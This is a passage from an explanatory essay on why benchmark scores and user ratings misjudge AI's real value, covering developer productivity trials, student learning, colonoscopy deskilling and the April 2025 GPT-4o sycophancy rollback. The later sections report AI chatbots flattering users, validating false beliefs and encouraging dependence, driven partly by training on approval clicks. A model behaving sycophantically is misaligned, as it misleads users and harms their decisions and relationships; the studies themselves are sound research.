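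Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They also knew their projects well enough to work fast without help. Becker and colleagues said that AI might save time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

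The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with how long tasks actually took, so they could generally tell a long task from a short one. But a developer who finishes a task using AI never sees how long it would have taken without AI.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

The slowdown surprised many people because the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. METR (2026) later tested whether patches that pass the benchmark's tests are good enough to use. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches for three of the benchmark's projects. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the patches, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

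The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

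Some rejected patches only had poor style, but others did not fix the problem or broke other code. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem, so overly strict tests seem to have been rare in this sample.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. On the other hand, the maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would normally require. Stronger models have since replaced all five, so the rejection rate of one half is a figure for 2025.

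### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task on their own. The trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

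METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting problems that AI could solve in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

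An invented example shows how each of these choices shrinks the measured effect. A typical developer has ten tasks. Eight take 4 hours with or without AI, and the other two take 10 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. One developer in four is an enthusiast, who has five tasks of each kind.

| Which tasks the trial measures | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
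| All tasks of all developers | 5.65 | 3.45 | 39% |
| Enthusiasts refuse to take part | 5.20 | 3.60 | 31% |
| The others also hold back one of their two AI-friendly tasks | 4.67 | 3.78 | 19% |
| They also abandon the remaining one if they can't use AI | 4.00 | 3.78 | 6% |

AI is just as useful in the last row as in the first. When developers refuse to take part or hold back tasks, the comparison is still fair for the remaining work, but that work is no longer typical. When they abandon tasks, the comparison becomes unfair, because the long tasks disappear only from the group without AI. Adjusting for forecast difficulty, as in the first trial, could correct some of that bias, but it can't recover tasks that developers never submitted. New York's surgical death rates similarly left out the patients whom surgeons turned away.

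Enthusiasm for AI was one cause, but METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the refusals affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but it can't say by how much.

Surveying developers is not a reliable way to measure how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. In March 2025, METR was running a study that found AI slowed developers down, though that study covered a different group and asked a different question. METR's staff, who knew about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

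Estimates of time savings based on records of AI use also tend to be high. In METR (2026), a researcher used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members would have taken by hand. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but the researcher believed the true gain in productivity was much smaller. One possible reason is that people give an agent jobs they would never have bothered to do by hand.

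### A company that doubled its output

Finishing tasks faster helps an employer only if the rest of the organization can keep up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on the tools.

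It reached the goal in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of the increase was due to AI, the team used a difference-in-differences design, as Dranove and colleagues had for heart surgery. The comparison group was developers whose AI use had stayed the same.

Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and kept rising with use to about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling occurred among both AI users and other developers, so it is unclear whether AI caused it. The 1.5 figure is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The study's basic model gave an average gain of 42 percent after adoption. Two methods designed for people who adopt at different times gave 14 and 18 percent, neither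 statistically significant.

Developers can also reach a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. He and colleagues found no sign of that, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But longer pull requests don't necessarily contain more work, because AI tends to produce longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines for the same forecast amount of work. The numbers of new features and bug fixes also rose, which is somewhat better evidence of a real gain.

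The extra code created a bottleneck in review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests, so quality did not drop suddenly. Reverts per developer still rose about 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, so the company had more bad changes to undo even though each change was no riskier. The revert count also excludes bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

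Studies disagree on whether AI-written code is harder to maintain. A paper by He and colleagues cites their earlier study of open-source projects, in which Cursor brought a brief increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. It also cites a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which found that programmers had no more trouble changing code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

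The company finished more changes, but it did not finish each change sooner. Pull requests that it labeled as AI-written took 22 percent longer from the first saved version to the end of review than others of similar size by the same author. The AI-written ones may have been more complex, and the figure leaves out any time AI saved before that first version. Public projects, by contrast, gave pull requests written by AI agents less review than human ones and merged them faster, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

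### Comparing one model with another

Since many developers won't work without AI, some researchers now compare a stronger model with a weaker one. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a natural experiment to make this comparison. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro.

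Hua followed 297 of these users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 4.3), which was not statistically significant. After five other model upgrades, the share fell by 0.9 points, also not a significant change.

The paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. Developers had merged about 93 percent of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so a better model had little room to raise the share. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95 percent themselves, mostly without anyone else's approval, so a merge reveals little about quality. Hua also counted merged pull requests per week after upgrades and found a rise of 2.4 percent, but the interval ran from a 4.9 percent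 fall to a 10.2 percent rise. One week may also be too short, since the gains at He's company grew with months of use.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that did find a difference. METR gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Nobody had to give up AI, so this design avoids most of the refusals. But the experiment covers only one task and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

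METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on a whole AI company. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. This estimate of the speedup is itself based on output scores, and it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

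### More hypotheses than scientists can test

Scientists report a bottleneck much like the one in code review. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Those who reported a net time saving from AI put it at nearly seven hours a week on average (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). Nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of the time they saved on checking the AI's output.

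Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

Suppose a laboratory comes up with 10 hypotheses a month and can test 8. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to 20, the laboratory still tests 8, and its backlog grows by 12 a month instead of 2. The scientists save time, but they produce no more results unless they use that time to run more experiments or pick better hypotheses to test. The software company could relieve its bottleneck by letting AI do more of the reviewing, but a biologist who has to grow cells or observe animals can't speed up testing that way.

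These figures are weaker evidence than the trials of programmers. The scientists estimated their own time savings, and METR's developers were badly wrong when they estimated theirs. The scientists also came from online panels that may attract frequent AI users.

### Which way the scores misled

In early 2025, benchmark scores made AI look more useful to experienced developers than it was. Models that could solve about half of the problems on SWE-bench Verified slowed these developers down on code they knew well. By early 2026 the tools were probably saving time, and METR's second trial probably understated how much. The maintainers' reviews suggest that benchmark scores overstated the share of 2025 models' code that was ready to use by about a factor of two.

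The evidence for the models of late 2026 is thinner, but it suggests that scores still overstate how well they do real work. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A model can fall short of that standard and still save people a great deal of time, as METR's pilot suggests. Counts of merged pull requests can mislead in both directions. They may have exaggerated AI's contribution at He's company, and in Hua's study they were too insensitive to rule out a real difference between models.

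## Learning and skill after the AI is taken away

The trials of programmers measured work that people did while they had the AI. Homework, by contrast, is meant to teach students to solve problems on their own. A trial that measures only homework done with the AI can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from one that also includes an exam taken without it.

### Practice and exams in a Turkish high school

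*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) measured students' performance both in practice and on an exam. The trial took place in fall 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms of a large high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practiced math problems in four 90-minute sessions and took an exam on the material without AI, books or notes.

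One group practiced without AI. A second practiced with GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. The table shows scores relative to the group without AI, whose scores are set at 100.

| | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
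| GPT Tutor | 227 | about 100 |

A school that used practice scores to choose between GPT Base and no AI would have adopted GPT Base and lowered its exam results. The students would not have warned the school, because they also misjudged how much they had learned.

Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". A student who copies an answer gets the mark but skips the reasoning the problem was meant to exercise. GPT Tutor left more of that reasoning to the student, which probably explains why its users did no worse on the exam. They did no better either, so the hints greatly raised practice scores but taught students no more than ordinary practice did.

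GPT Tutor both withheld answers and drew on teachers' guidance, so the trial can't show which safeguard mattered. It may not have been withholding answers. In a 2026 experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. However, the AI was giving feedback on the students' own work, so seeing the answer probably did not replace trying the problem themselves.

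### Explaining the material or doing the work

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection could credibly establish cause and effect. Many of the others weren't designed to. Of the 868 papers added for the latest update, 201 were randomized trials or used another design with a comparison group, and 32 of those met the review's standard.

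Walker and colleagues concluded that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand new material than when it does the work for them, although neither use has consistent effects.

Barcaui (2025) had 85 Brazilian business students prepare a presentation with or without ChatGPT. The students with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. They may have scored lower partly because they spent less time on the subject.

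Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared text problems with graph problems in 3.2 million records from students doing their normal coursework on ALEKS, an online math platform. Students can easily paste a text problem into a chatbot, but a problem that involves a graph is harder to enter, so the graph problems serve as a control for anything that affected math learning in general. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of solving text problems fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems.

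The evidence on explanations and guided practice is more favorable but uneven. In one of the largest trials, Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied 6,997 American middle school students and gave some of them an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations. The students with the tutor worked through fewer questions, and their overall results on a later test did not improve.

### Two trials that found learning gains

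In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and returned about a week later to take another test and write another essay, also without AI.

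| | Without AI access | With AI access | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test right after studying | 56.3% | 63.5% | 0.28 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 53.9% | 0.21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would lift an average student above about 58 percent of the comparison group. The first test had only five questions, so the immediate gain amounts to about a third of a question. About 30 percent of the students who were allowed to use AI didn't, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

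The main difference from the Turkish trial may be what students used the AI for. More than half of those with access asked it to explain concepts, and 29 percent had it draft text. They also spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching. Both groups studied for the same amount of time on average, so the AI could not have done harm by reducing study time, as it may have in Brazil.

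Contractor and Reyes also report that students who mainly had the AI write for them handed in better essays than the comparison group in the first session, but had lost that advantage a week later. This fits the Stanford review's conclusion but adds little support for it, because only 9 percent of the AI users, probably about seven people, used the AI this way. They also chose to do so, and students who delegate their essays may differ from the rest in other ways.

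The second trial lasted longer and took place in ordinary classrooms. Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) studied 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in one group built half of their math lessons around Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini. According to Walker and colleagues, math scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with normal lessons, and more among students already good at math. The teachers also set the objectives, had students work in pairs and led class discussions, so the gain came from the chatbot and the teaching together, and a student using the same chatbot without a teacher or classmates might not see it.

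The economist David Deming became more optimistic after reading 75 studies, most of them randomized trials. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) counts 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, Deming looked at 14 studies whose plans were public in advance and found that 9 were positive, nearly the same share. But with only 14 studies, the 95 percent interval for that share runs from about 35 to 87 percent, and the count would exclude any registered trial whose results were never released. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, gives another reason for caution about positive findings, reporting on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education.

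None of this evidence settles whether the gains last. Walker and colleagues found follow-up tests in which some gains persisted for up to a week, but nothing that established a longer benefit.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

AI may keep students from acquiring a skill and may cause experienced professionals to lose one they already have. The best-known evidence of this loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate is a fairly good surrogate outcome, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

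Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because of a separate trial, they used it only on randomly chosen days, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

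The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent afterward (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

As with the readmission penalties, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes, and the Polish study had no centers without AI to show what would have happened anyway. One important change came on January 1, 2022, when Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program. The centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and busier doctors may have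 looked less carefully. The correction for case mix could remove only part of these effects, since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of patients.

Examinations with AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3 percent, which was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But a change in patients could also have lowered the rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill.

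In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. Sánchez called the result an early signal and listed seasonal variation among the other possible causes. Budzyń and colleagues agreed, in a published reply to letters, that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

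A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that includes growths other than adenomas but excludes smaller growths.

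| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), which is compatible with a moderate loss of skill but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. If AI erodes skill, more exposure should erode it more, and these doctors had used AI for about 180 examinations each, whereas the Polish data include only about 40 per doctor, not counting screening patients or the first weeks. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjustment their later results were no better than their first ones (odds ratio 1.03), so they had not learned from it or measurably lost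 skill.

The Norwegian study is also a before-and-after comparison, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. It is still some evidence against a large, rapid loss of skill. Neither study shows what happens after years of use.

### When unaided ability matters

All of these studies distinguish what people achieve with the tool (assisted performance) from what they can do without it (lasting ability). The two can differ widely. Deming describes a Brown University course that banned AI, where students averaged 96 percent on a take-home midterm and 49 percent on a supervised final. Cheating may not explain the whole gap, since the exams were different and many students dropped out before the final, but the midterm was evidently a poor measure of what students knew.

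For many uses, assisted performance is the right thing to measure. Someone who uses a chatbot once a year to fill in a tax form wants a correct form and doesn't need to learn tax law. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about doctors in a letter on the Polish study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and focus on other things, as they did with calculators. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless unless people lack the skills they need when the tool is missing or wrong.

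How much a missing tool matters depends on how often it is missing:

overall rate = a × (rate with AI) + (1 − a) × (rate without AI)

Here a is the share of cases in which AI is available. Suppose a doctor used to find adenomas in 28 percent of patients and now finds them in 34 percent with AI but only 22 percent without it. The doctor does better overall than before if AI is available in more than half of cases. At 90 percent availability, the overall rate is 32.8 percent. If the Polish figures reflected the effect of AI, doctors would not do better overall at any level of availability, because the rate with AI was below the original 28.4 percent.

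Even a tool that is always available can be wrong, and someone has to notice when it is. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten British mammogram readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they typically caught 71 percent when working alone and 39 percent with its prompts. The test contained far more AI errors than a clinic would see, and it measured reliance during the task, with no period of lost practice. But if doctors also lost the ability to find those cancers alone, warning them to ignore the AI would not help.

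Lasting ability matters most for people who are still learning, because later skills build on earlier ones. A student who can't do fractions will struggle to tell whether a chatbot's algebra makes sense. The evidence from workplaces is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar code library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another experiment, by Autor and colleagues (2026), practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

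Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with it switched off. The Polish centers already had days without AI, but they would also have needed to track centers that had not yet introduced it to distinguish a loss of skill from a change in patients.

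## User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The Turkish students who practiced with a plain chatbot learned less and did not notice. A company that runs a chatbot is unlikely to notice either, because it never sees the exam results. It sees whether users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, which of two answers they prefer, and how often they come back. Millions of people supply these signals at almost no cost to the company. But approval is only a surrogate outcome for being helped. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o because these signals were favorable, then withdrew it within days.

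### What changed in training

OpenAI explained the episode briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal,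 which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training combines two scores for each answer, with a weight w on approval:

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × approval

| | Main score | Approval | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

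Training favors the candid answer when w is below 0.4 and the flattering one when it is above. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns. OpenAI did not disclose the actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

### Why OpenAI released it

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of a model's abilities and behavior, tests its safety, and has in-house experts try it. It also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. The automated tests of the April update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

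Some of the expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had previously discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of its release tests measured it. The company relied on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

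The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which training had just begun to reward. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The first Kenyan study had a similar problem with its AI graders.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

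OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also planned a trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities, but later experiments suggest that neither measure would solve the problem.

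### What flattery does to users

OpenAI's accounts don't measure how the update affected the people who used it. The best evidence on the effects of flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had decided that they were. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the GPT-4o version they tested dated from November 2024, so the April update worsened an existing tendency.

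Three randomized experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either defended or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after a flattering reply than after a critical one.

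| | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person, and 50 percent of those who had read a flattering reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. In the second experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply. These participants trusted the writer more than those who thought it was an AI, but the reply did not sway them more.

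A company that looked only at the last two rows would conclude that the flattering model was better. The first two rows are harder to interpret than they seem, because the comparison model was not neutral. In the live chats, its instructions were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference combines the effect of flattery with the effect of criticism. Nobody had established who was at fault in participants' own conflicts, so some of those who felt no need to apologize may have been right. Apart from the messages, the experiments measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

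Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering version of GPT-4o with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that criticism accounted for some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although blame is not the same as willingness to apologize.

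Their main experiment lasted three weeks and randomly assigned 1,364 participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters, which the researchers chose so that thoughtless agreement could do harm. Users of the flattering version felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful. But at the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small and was not one of the experiment's main outcomes. It also compares one chatbot with another, so it doesn't tell us whether people would have been happier without a chatbot.

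This experiment counts against OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction, because users still preferred the flattering chatbot after three weeks. Letting users choose a personality may not help much either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. Most of them said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

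### How users rated conversations that could harm them

Experiments can't show how often flattery causes trouble in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such trouble in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They called a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might agree that a user's family was spying on them, call a partner "toxic", or write a breakup message for the user to send unchanged.

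One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "mild" rating counts as agreeing with a "moderate" one.

Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. For a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

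To find out what users thought of such conversations, the team analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Higher |
| Signs that the user had come to believe something false | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted someone else's | Lower |

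The result in the last row is partly true by definition. The team often recognized these cases because the user came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me", and people who regret following advice are likely to rate it badly. The second row is more troubling because users who had adopted a false belief, and in some cases ended relationships or lost money as a result, were still pleased with the conversation, which means ratings miss harms that users haven't yet recognized.

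These data are observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The researchers also couldn't tell how the same users would have rated more careful answers. Still, if people disliked the answers they received, the ratings should have been lower.

Training on people's preferences doesn't necessarily make a model's answers more disempowering. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude answer each one 32 times. They then selected the best answers using a preference model, which predicts which answers people would favor. This model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. The answers it selected were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so it did little to encourage or correct the problem.

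### Loneliness and time spent with a chatbot

Companies also track engagement, or how much people use a product. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day may be getting a lot out of it or avoiding other people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice).

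On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. The differences between versions were also small. With time spent held constant, users of the neutral voice ended up 0.04 points less lonely than users of text on a scale from 1 to 4, or about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Users of the expressive voice were 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their own.

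The version affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 with text. If the voice does harm by keeping people talking longer, an analysis that holds talking time constant will miss that harm.

At the end of the study, people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on it. This pattern received much of the attention, but the researchers had not randomized how long people talked to the chatbot. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes part of the difference between heavy and light users. This adjustment can't account for someone who lost a friend in the second week and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

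It is even harder to establish cause from a survey that questions people only once. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to more anxiety and depression, but note that the direction of the link is unclear. AI may have made people feel worse, people who already felt bad may have turned to AI, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may have led to both.

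A link like this can appear even if AI does no harm. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and that AI has no effect on loneliness. Half of the lonely people use AI as a friend, compared with a quarter of the other 800. Then 100 of the 300 users (33 percent) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14 percent), so users are more than twice as likely to be lonely.

A randomized experiment with first-semester college students avoids this problem. For two weeks, some texted daily with another new student and others with a chatbot that, according to Fortune (2026), was built to act like an "ideal friend". The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted a student and by about 2 percent among those who texted the chatbot. Writing one sentence a day in a journal also reduced it by about 2 percent. The chatbot therefore helped much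 less than a fellow student did, but it did not make the students lonelier, at least within two weeks.

### What ratings are good for

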